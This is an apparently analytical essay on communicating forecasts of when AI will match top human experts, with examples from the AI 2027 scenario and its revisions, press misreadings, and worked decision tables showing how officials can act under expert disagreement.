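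Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested more directly how people react to AI dates. In a sample of 2,440 US adults, they told three groups that experts expected AI to threaten many kinds of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally made people no more worried about losing jobs than later ones did, and no more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. With the three groups combined, reading a forecast slightly raised concern about unemployment but didn't change opinions on policy.

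Oddly, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' guess that a distant date seemed more credible, though they didn't measure credibility. The finding doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, since one group can pass a statistical threshold that another just misses. The survey also ran in March 2024, when AI was much weaker and 2026 must have sounded far-fetched.

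The experiment gave each group a single date, so it doesn't show how people would react to a distribution. But the early date got no more attention than the late one, which weakens the excuse that only a single early date will get people's attention. Talk of distant dangers also doesn't seem to distract people from present ones. In an experiment at the University of Zurich, people who read about existential threats from AI became more afraid of them but remained much more worried about job losses and biased decisions.

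### A bad statement and a better one

Here is how the researcher might report the two experts' forecasts if she were in a hurry.

> Experts say AGI is a serious possibility in the next few years and may well arrive by 2034, although there is considerable uncertainty.

Nearly every phrase in it has a problem. The official doesn't learn what AGI means or that the "experts" are two people who disagree. "Serious possibility" could mean 20% or 80%, and "the next few years" could end in 2029 or 2031. The year 2034 is the average of the two median dates, not the median of the combined forecast. In the experiments, vague caveats like the last clause lowered trust. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, the researcher can still say she only called it a possibility.

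A single sentence can do much better.

> The average of two experts' forecasts gives a 50% chance that AI will match top human experts at nearly all mental work by the end of 2032. The two forecasts are 75% and 25%. The average will fall to about 30% if 2028 ends without such AI.

This sentence includes the milestone, the date, the probability, the spread, the source and one event that would change the forecast. If the official has time for a paragraph, she can add the other deadlines and say what the experts disagree about.

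> I count the milestone as reached when AI can do nearly all mental work at least as well as the best people in each field, even if the company that built it hasn't released it. The average of two experts' forecasts gives a 30% chance of this by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2032 and a little over 70% by the end of 2040. That leaves more than one chance in four that it happens later or never. The 50% for 2032 is the midpoint between one expert's 75% and the other's 25%, so it isn't evidence that the odds are even. I gave the forecasts equal weight because I couldn't find a mistake in either, and the evidence for any particular date is limited. The experts disagree mainly about whether AI that does AI research will keep speeding up its own progress. I would move toward the earlier forecast if a leading company handed its research over to AI and the research kept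 accelerating for a year, and toward the later one if a shortage of computing power slowed the research back to its old pace.

The table is for anyone who has to use the forecast in a plan. Its last column shows what the average would become if the first deadline passed and nothing else changed.

| Milestone reached by the end of | Expert A | Expert B | Average | Average if not reached by the end of 2028 |
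|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | 30% | – |
| 2030 | 63% | 18% | 40% | 14% |
| 2032 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 29% |
| 2040 | 90% | 55% | 73% | 61% |

To get the last column, the researcher removes the 30% for 2028 and rescales the rest. Giving this column in advance keeps readers from suspecting her of making excuses when the figures drop in January 2029. It also fits ODNI's advice to name the signs that would change a judgment.

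She has deliberately left out an 80% interval. The average puts about 27% on "after 2040, or never", and neither expert divided that category further. The date by which arrival is 90% likely might be 2060 or 2200, or there might be no such date, so she would have to make up the interval's upper end.

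## How the AI 2027 forecast was published, misread and revised

The AI Futures Project followed much of this advice when it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It forecast separate milestones, stated its uncertainty and put its models online. Many readers still remembered only a single year, and newspapers later reported that the authors had abandoned it.

### A story set in the likeliest year

At the launch, the AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarised the plot. AI agents arrive by 2026, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows late that year. The story then splits into two endings, an AI takeover and a sort of utopia. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. A story like that has to give its events specific dates, so it can't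 show the range of dates its writers consider possible.

The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year, but their medians were later. For AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 during the writing, but the team kept that year because it was still his most likely one and "because it would be annoying to change". The post suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

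Kokotajlo also wrote, in a post introducing *AI 2027*, that the authors were "highly uncertain, of course". FutureSearch, the forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind the story, says in its own piece titled *AI 2027* that it put less probability on "soon" than the rest of the team. But the scenario's title gave the year without any caveats, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their "best guess" in *AI 2027*. Most people would take a best guess to be what the authors expect, not something with a one-in-five chance.

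### Three statistics that readers confused

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction that distinguished three ways of summarising a forecast: the mode, the median and the "arrival date with median parameters". The last is the single date a model produces when the modeler sets every input to its median value. It can differ a good deal from the median date across many runs with randomly drawn inputs.

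An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose two steps remain before a milestone, and each has a 37% chance of taking one year, a 33% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking five, independently of the other.

| Summary | How to get it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest length for each step | 1 + 1 | 2 years |
| Mode | The likeliest total, at 24% | 3 years |
| Median parameters | 2 + 2 | 4 years |
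| Median | The chance is 49% after four years and 71% after six | 6 years |

Someone who read "three years" in one article and "six years" in another would conclude that the forecaster had doubled her estimate, when she hadn't changed her mind. The top row shows how scenario writers can go wrong by always choosing the likeliest next step. Their story would reach the milestone in two years, which has only a 14% chance of happening.

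### What the newspapers got wrong

The confusion began when the AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* on 31 December 2025. The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline".

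The AI Futures Project objected that *Inc*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027, and that several newspapers had compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's output at median parameters. The newspapers presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, but the dates came from Lifland's settings, and the two men's medians for AI that matches top experts were then about four years apart.

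Two articles included caveats that made no difference to their conclusions. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the *Guardian*'s story, mentions that 2027 was only the "most likely" date and that some of the team expected later ones. It then compares 2027 with the early 2030s for autonomous coding as if the two dates were the same kind of estimate. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by 一色, the editor of a Japanese technology site, reported a delay of about four years, to May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. It warned that these were representative values, not certainties, but it attributed the delay to shortages of power, data centres and chips and left out the smaller speed-up from AI that the project had stressed.

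Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller delay than comparing the scenario's late 2027 with the new 2034 date, which gives about seven years. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, roughly two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, roughly three and a half. The newspapers were still right that the authors now expected a later date.

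The authors accepted part of the blame for the comparison of unlike dates because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so they included a table of both in the correction. They didn't accept that they had sounded confident, but they added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. They pointed out that the website had labelled the default settings as Lifland's, but changed the default to Kokotajlo's anyway. That helps a journalist writing about Kokotajlo, but anyone who ignores the label can now misquote Lifland instead. Showing both authors' dates side by side would have been safer.

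### How the dates moved

This table follows the two authors' medians for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

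Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that their medians had moved a year and a half earlier, and the April 2026 row subtracts that amount. They gave four main reasons. They had switched to a newer version of METR's time horizons and added data from three recent models. They had also shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought full automation of coding would require, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

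Some supporting evidence came from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. Some researchers at AI companies were also still predicting automated research sooner than Kokotajlo and colleagues did. The group considered these predictions only weak evidence, since many other researchers expected later dates.

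In August the dates barely moved, but the method changed. Lifland and colleagues now relied most on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that the factor was 2, that it would be 20 at full automation, and that the amount above 1 doubled every five months. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the growth was slower.

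The August post also settled whether the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The group's notes had implied that its dates allowed for government intervention and other such slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none. From then on, every forecast assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Any difference between the earlier and later dates may therefore come partly from this change in assumptions.

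The November update was much larger. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Now Lifland and colleagues all thought it would likely arrive in 2027, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. They inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does also pointed to late 2027.

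The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later had second thoughts. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, not whether automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts at everything else. People who expect late dates usually doubt that second step, and they can read METR's report and still doubt it. This is a good objection to a large change in the date for AI that beats top experts, but not to a large change in the date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

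Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers got more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. If the total speed-up is a factor of 2, that leaves about 1.6 for AI, which isn't far below 1.7. For computing power to matter as much as AI, as Tadepalli expects, the increase would have to be considerably larger than a doubling.

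### Whether the November title was an assertion

The update's title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the text never gives a probability for an "intelligence explosion". If the phrase means the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could start one, the title roughly matches the text, since the authors think that arrival is likely in 2027. If it means that AI will have overtaken top experts at nearly everything, they put the chance at 35–65%, so the title predicts something that some of them think is less likely than not.

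The title also omits the condition that nobody deliberately slows development much. Suppose "likely" means 65% without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown big enough to push the milestone past 2027. The overall chance is then 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%, for something the title says "will happen". The omission is odd because the same post calls for such a slowdown, and its authors hope their forecast will turn out to be irrelevant.

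The words "after all" cause a different problem, because they suggest that the group had predicted 2027, abandoned that prediction and then turned out to be right. In January the group had complained about newspapers reporting that it had predicted 2027 and then abandoned the prediction. Within hours of publishing the post, Lifland and colleagues added the subtitle "Our timelines have shortened", which is accurate, hard to misread and would have made a better title.

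"Looks like" is a hedge, which on van Elswyk's account signals that the authors don't claim to know. Read that way, the title is a speculation in Goldberg's sense, and the text supports that speculation for a Superhuman AI Researcher. But the post also calls a pause "incredibly urgent", which invites people to act, and many of them will treat the title as a finding. The title works as a hedged assertion for readers who reach the third paragraph, where the probabilities and the condition appear, but it is too strong for everyone else. A more accurate title, using no more words, would have been "A superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 unless development slows".

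Some accounts of the forecast soon dropped its hedges. Kokotajlo posted that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", then said what METR's findings would imply if METR was right. Mother Jones quoted the first sentence and his statement that he was scared, sad and angry, but replaced the condition with an ellipsis. The article later said that such dangers are more likely a few years away. Tadepalli reports the 35–65% correctly, but in the next sentence summarizes it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027.

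### Good practice or adjustable models

Few forecasters have documented their revisions as openly as the AI Futures Project. Between the end of December 2025 and November 2026, it published a new model, a correction and three dated updates. Its dates moved both earlier and later, and it gave its reasons even when they were unflattering. The history of forecasts it published in January goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of around 2070. The changes were also small relative to the project's stated uncertainty, since a shift of two or three years is unremarkable for someone whose 80% interval covers more than twenty.

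A forecaster who revises often may still be reacting too slowly. Lifland's median moved five times between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, each time to an earlier date. A forecaster who can guess the direction of her next revision should make it now. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report, arguing that many people were making updates in November that they should have made months earlier.

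The harsher reading is that the models follow their authors' intuitions. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the models behind *AI 2027*. Among other things, titotal objected to the accelerating curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, because the authors had little evidence for it and it made the starting point matter too little. The arithmetic supports the second objection. If the first doubling takes seven months, an AI that begins with tasks a thousand times shorter needs ten more doublings but reaches the milestone only about 16 months later. At a constant pace, the ten doublings would add 70 months.

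Lifland acknowledged mistakes and corrected the model, but continued to defend the approach. His median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to the corrections and to "downlift", presumably METR's finding that experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. A critic therefore helped change the forecast, which is to the authors' credit, but the change also shows that the published date had depended partly on errors.

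Kokotajlo has openly acknowledged that intuition influences his forecasts. When he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had developed. He added that he probably found it convincing because recent events, such as the slowdown in gains from pretraining, had already shaped his intuitions. In August 2026 he was struck that three ways of extrapolating to automated coding gave him nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had supplied the main inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried to choose inputs without looking at the results, though Lifland saw a simplified model's results first.

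The November forecast has a related weakness. METR's estimate was very unlikely under the model, but the authors kept the model and used only the few runs that matched the estimate. Those runs had unusual combinations of inputs, which nobody had much reason to test before. The authors looked for what the model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations, which don't need the full model, are better support for 2027.

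Still, the forecasters who had named a scenario after 2027 spent 2025 moving their estimates away from that date, although keeping it would have been easier. This doesn't fit the charge that their numbers merely follow their wishes. Intuition also sometimes did better than the model. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, two years later than the model's, because he suspected that the model was missing something. By August 2026, he thought his own date looked more accurate.

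Readers need to know how much of each revision came from new data and how much from a change of judgment, and the April update lets them estimate this roughly. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon from three years to one because of how impressive he found Opus 4.6. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each, which is about a third of the 18 months by which his date for automated coding moved. A reader who found the model less impressive can add the six months back.

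## Reporting to people who must decide now

The official has to settle a budget and can't wait for the experts to agree. He may not need to, because two experts whose forecasts differ by decades can still give him the same advice. The researcher can check whether they do before she tries to work out which of them is right.

### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose the official's department will lose $1 billion if AI matches top human experts by the end of 2028 and the department hasn't prepared. A plan made now would avoid the whole loss, but the department would pay for it whether or not AI reaches that level by then. Without the plan, the department's expected loss is the probability that AI does so times $1 billion. So the official should prepare if that probability exceeds the cost of the plan divided by the loss it avoids.

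In the two-expert example, Expert A puts the probability of arrival by the end of 2028 at 0.50, Expert B puts it at 0.10, and the average is 0.30. Here is what each probability implies for plans at three prices.

| Cost of the plan | Threshold | Expert A (0.50) | Expert B (0.10) | Average (0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.05 | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| $200 million | 0.20 | Prepare | Don't prepare | Prepare |
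| $600 million | 0.60 | Don't prepare | Don't prepare | Don't prepare |

If the plan costs $50 million, the researcher can tell the official without hedging that both forecasts justify it, because even on B's figure he would expect to lose $100 million without it. She should still give him the two probabilities and the threshold, so that he can see what would change the advice, but she needn't spend his time on the dispute about automated research.

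If the plan costs $600 million, she should report that neither forecast justifies it, but that A is fairly close. Raising A to the threshold would take evidence 1.5 times as likely if the milestone will arrive by the deadline as if it won't, while for B the ratio would have to be 13.5. She might also ask whether part of the plan could be done for less.

At $200 million the two experts' forecasts lead to different decisions, so the official needs to hear about the disagreement. The researcher can ask him whether he trusts B more than three times as much as A, which is easier to answer than which expert is right. If he doesn't, he should prepare, because a weighted average of 0.50 and 0.10 exceeds 0.20 whenever A gets more than a quarter of the weight.

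The official would also benefit from finding out which expert is right. Preparing now would cost him $200 million. If he could first learn which expert's figure to use, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, he would either prepare for $200 million or not prepare and expect to lose $100 million, an average of $150 million. So he should pay up to $50 million for the answer, if it came in time. At the other two prices for preparing, the answer would be worth nothing to him because he would make the same decision either way. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". That is true for many decisions, but an official whose preparations cost $50 million can go ahead without it.

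The right probability to use in the rule depends on how long the plan takes. A plan that won't be ready until the end of 2028 is no help if the milestone arrives before then. If it helps only with arrivals from 2029 to 2032, the relevant figures are A's 0.25 and B's 0.15, which are much closer together. For a programme that will be ready at the end of 2032 and useful until 2040, they are A's 0.15 and B's 0.30. At a threshold of 0.20, only B's forecast, which is the later one, now supports the programme.

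### Deciding with a range of probabilities

The researcher may prefer to keep the experts' figures as a range, from 0.10 to 0.50, instead of averaging them. The official can use the range as he would a single number unless the threshold lies inside it, as it does for the $200 million plan. In that case, he needs another rule to decide.

He could compare the worst expected result of each option. Preparing costs $200 million whatever the probability, while not preparing has an expected loss of $100 million to $500 million, so by this rule he should prepare. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, calls the rule arguably too cautious because it depends only on the worst case. If the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the rule would have him pay almost $1 billion for the plan, as though arrival were certain. He could instead take a weighted average of the worst and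 best cases, but then he has to choose the weight.

Bradley and colleagues recommend a method that the economist Brian Hill proposed in 2013, in which the range depends on the stakes. They start with several ranges, one inside another. In their example, a forecaster's best estimate of the chance of rain is 0.4 to 0.6. She is more confident that the right figure lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and more confident still in 0.1 to 0.9. She can use the narrow range for a minor decision, but for a major one she should use a wider range, in which she has more confidence, and then apply a rule such as the worst-case comparison. People already behave like this. Someone might board a bus without a ticket on a rough guess that inspectors are rare, but nobody should build a nuclear plant near a town on an equally rough guess about accidents.

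Hill's method could be applied to arrival by the end of 2028. The two ways of combining A and B give a narrow range of 0.25 to 0.30. The experts' own figures give a middle range of 0.10 to 0.50, and a wide range of, say, 0.02 to 0.80 might cover every peer the researcher can't dismiss. Suppose a small office can spend $35,000 to avoid a loss of $100,000, and a ministry can spend $350 million to avoid a loss of $1 billion. The threshold for spending is 0.35 in both cases, so anyone relying on the average of 0.30 would reject both plans. Under Hill's method, the office uses the narrow range, where the worst expected loss is $30,000, and doesn't spend the money. The ministry uses at least the middle range, where the worst expected loss is $500 million, and prepares.

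The method also divides the work sensibly, since the researcher supplies the ranges and the official decides how much is at stake and how cautious to be. Bradley and colleagues point out that a scientist who reports at only one level of confidence has made part of that choice for the reader. They found no case in which the IPCC had answered the same question at two levels, and they recommend doing so where the evidence allows. The researcher could tell the official that her combined estimate is 25–30%, that the two experts give 10% and 50%, and that some people she takes seriously give estimates outside even that wider range.

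A wide enough range of probabilities can justify any choice. If an option is acceptable whenever some probability in the range favours it, then at a threshold of 0.20 the official may prepare or not, and can cite an expert either way. Hill's method avoids this only if the official sets his level of caution before he sees the result. Otherwise he can pick the range that gives the answer he wanted. Worst-case reasoning also gets harder when preparing could itself do damage, because each option then has a severe worst case.

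The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate policy, would dispense with ranges. He advises people who lack firm probabilities to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Whether scientists could apply the range method consistently is also disputed. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't implement a closely related model coherently and might mislead readers if it tried. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied that they had proposed only an incremental change to make findings more consistent and more useful for decisions. They had conceded earlier that two groups may mean different things by "high confidence". The researcher can avoid this problem by saying whose opinions each range covers.

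She can follow Broome for most decisions and use a range only when the decision threshold falls inside it. Even then, a range doesn't justify every choice, since no figure between 0.10 and 0.50 justifies refusing the $50 million plan.

### How much policy should depend on dates

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord describes two mistakes he thinks are common in policy. A minister who hears that experts can't rule out a late date may plan for that date because it suits him. Ord compares him to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't, because the experts find that credible too. Other officials wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord expects that to happen only when AI is already transforming the world and only the bluntest responses are left.

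Ord recommends hedging. He says governments should put more effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it then. But he worries that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on early dates instead of hedging. Some of the most valuable work, such as founding a research field or training students, takes years to pay off. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

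That figure depends heavily on whose forecast we use. If we spread each expert's probability evenly within the periods, a project that pays off at the end of 2031 keeps about 31% of its value on A's forecast, 79% on B's and 55% on the average of the two. Using the average, the project is worth choosing if its full value is at least 1.8 times that of the best quick alternative. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so many long projects would meet this threshold.

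In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. He puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development. He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety should probably switch to work that could bring about a slowdown or pause within 6 to 12 months, such as lobbying California's government. A median in early 2028 leaves about half the probability for later dates, when the projects they abandoned might have succeeded. But his argument depends more on his claim that in many of the worst futures a slowdown has to begin within the year than on the median. Someone who accepts that claim can reasonably favour urgent work even if they think superintelligence is less likely to arrive that early.

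A forecast of short timelines can also make people give up. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people in AI safety no longer hope for a policy solution, and call this premature. California had just proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

RAND's reviewers, Sarma and colleagues, prefer to start with measures that help on any timeline. They suggest that governments hire technical experts, build the capacity to test AI systems, track what the systems can do and set up forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety rules assume that AI arrives early, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes that it arrives late. Officials who adopt such policies should say which timeline they assume and what would make them reconsider,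 such as AI doing more than half of AI research.

Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of a policy to its subject. Security measures should take effect as soon as someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, and should be based on the earlier plausible dates. Support for research can continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement if governments have already built the systems to pay and retrain them, which takes years.

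"Useful on any timeline" is a slight overstatement, as the reviewers partly admit, because many of their measures would come too late under the shortest forecasts. Under A's forecast, a testing agency that takes four years to build has a more than 60% chance of being finished after the milestone. The measures also cost money that could go to present problems, and badly designed early rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure. Robust measures are a good place to start, but the official still has to compare their cost with the probability that he will need them.

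Planners need timeline forecasts, even though some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that talking about timelines is mostly a distraction. These campaigners think the danger is already close enough to act on, and that a strategy that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. They have seen people drop projects that would have peaked in 2029 for faster and worse ones, as though work finished after the median date didn't count. That is a good complaint about how people use medians, but a funder choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one still needs a distribution. Many officials also don't yet share the campaigners' belief that the danger is close. Even a pause, which might help on any timeline, has drawbacks that an official can weigh only with some idea of what would happen without it.

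### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A car insurer can justify a probability with past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in history is similar enough to extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters are guessing. They cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the figure from the lowest quarter of superforecasters.

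Good track records wouldn't help much, because they show little about how well forecasters estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take about a hundred million forecasts to show that someone who never goes below 1% is worse than someone who gets every small probability right. Yet the difference matters in a cost-benefit analysis, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development.

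Their political argument is that a democratic government has to justify its policies to the people those policies burden, and shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a relevant track record and the policies involved are often less drastic. But they warn that the way a milestone is defined can make a forecast meaningless. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in exams.

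The researcher's forecast for 2028 falls between an extinction estimate and a benchmark forecast. A and B differ by a factor of five, not a hundred, and neither gives a tiny probability, so the point about rare events doesn't apply. But neither expert has a track record on AGI itself.

One reader of the essay replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. An official who rejects the $200 million plan because of its cost is acting as though the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 were below 20%.

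The argument about justification is stronger, but it applies to some policies much more than to others. A department can prepare a contingency plan without first convincing every citizen that the probability is above 5%. But a government that wants to stop companies from releasing open models should be able to give the people who would lose out more justification than the average of two disputed forecasts.

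### What the international report tells governments

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* for policymakers in this position, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The 2024 interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, summarised the disagreement very briefly, noting that some experts expected slow progress, some rapid and some extremely rapid. The 2026 edition presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress and treats them all as plausible.

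| Progress after 2025 | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant for computer work that can't easily learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks | Moore's law |
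| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

An official can learn much more about what to prepare for from the scenarios than from words like "slow" or "rapid". Bengio and colleagues also explain what experts disagree about, including whether AI's skill at mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields. They call contingency planning across several scenarios essential, but they give no probabilities for the four scenarios, so a minister can easily plan for whichever one he prefers.

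A pilot study asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. An official whose threshold for acting is 5% doesn't need to decide which group is right, but one whose threshold is 15% does, because 15% falls between the two medians.

The report, published in February, projected that if the trend continued, AI would be able to complete software projects lasting hours, with 80% success, by 2027–2028. METR's figure for May 2026 was already above three hours.

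### Forecasts that change what they predict

In November 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was due to brief the leaders of the 27 EU countries. Freedom Bunker's *"That's Terrifying"* (2026) reports that Hinton had been warning that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, but now planned to pass on safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning that it might happen within 18 months. If leaders act on such a warning, they may change when AI reaches that point.

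Forecasts can hasten or delay what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of early arrival attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but also make regulation seem more urgent. Moore's law began as an observation about the past and became a target for the chip industry because companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it.

Some forecasters openly hope to prevent what they predict. Jurkovic uses his early-2028 median, which assumes no slowdown, to argue for slowing down. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international deal. The AI Futures Project had already published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, which *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered in July. Such a deal looks some way off. According to the Center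 for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, the American and Chinese presidents set up a dialogue on AI at their White House summit but agreed nothing about slowing AI down.

A forecast should therefore state the policy it assumes. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why with the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. A forecaster who was sure that people would deflect it could put the risk of extinction near zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to deflect it. The reader doubted that anyone could define a similar baseline for AI risk, since companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. A baseline is easier to define for dates, because people can picture a future with "no deliberate slowdown", although the forecaster should say whether a company's voluntary delay or an emergency shutdown in California would count as one.

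Which figure the official needs depends on what he is deciding. Suppose the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 0.30 without a slowdown and 0.05 with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 0.20, so the overall probability is 0.25. If he is preparing his department for events he can't influence, he should use 0.25, and a $270 million plan that looked worthwhile at 0.30 isn't worthwhile at that probability. If he is deciding whether to support a slowdown, he needs the 0.30 and the 0.05, which show how much difference a slowdown would make. The 0.25 doesn't help with that decision because it already includes a guess about what he and others will do.

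The researcher should also ask A and B what they assumed. Suppose A's 0.50 assumes no slowdown, while B's 0.10 includes a 50% chance of a slowdown that would prevent arrival by the end of 2028. If B also assumed no slowdown, B's figure would be 0.20, and the average would be 0.35 instead of 0.30. Part of their apparent disagreement about AI would then be about politics, which the official may know more about than either expert.

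## Scoring forecasts and changing whom you trust

Expert A gave a probability of 0.50 that AI would match top human experts by the end of 2028, and Expert B gave 0.10. At the start of 2029 the researcher will know whether it did. Neither expert said it was certain or impossible, so the result won't prove either of them right, though she may feel that it does. She needs a way to work out how much the result should change her trust in each expert's forecasts for 2032 and 2040.

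### Forecasts that someone can score

Scoring a forecast requires an event, a deadline, a probability and an agreed way to decide whether the event happened. The agreed way can fail unexpectedly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would do in 2025. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. The median answer was 40%, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories in April, so nobody could score the answers.

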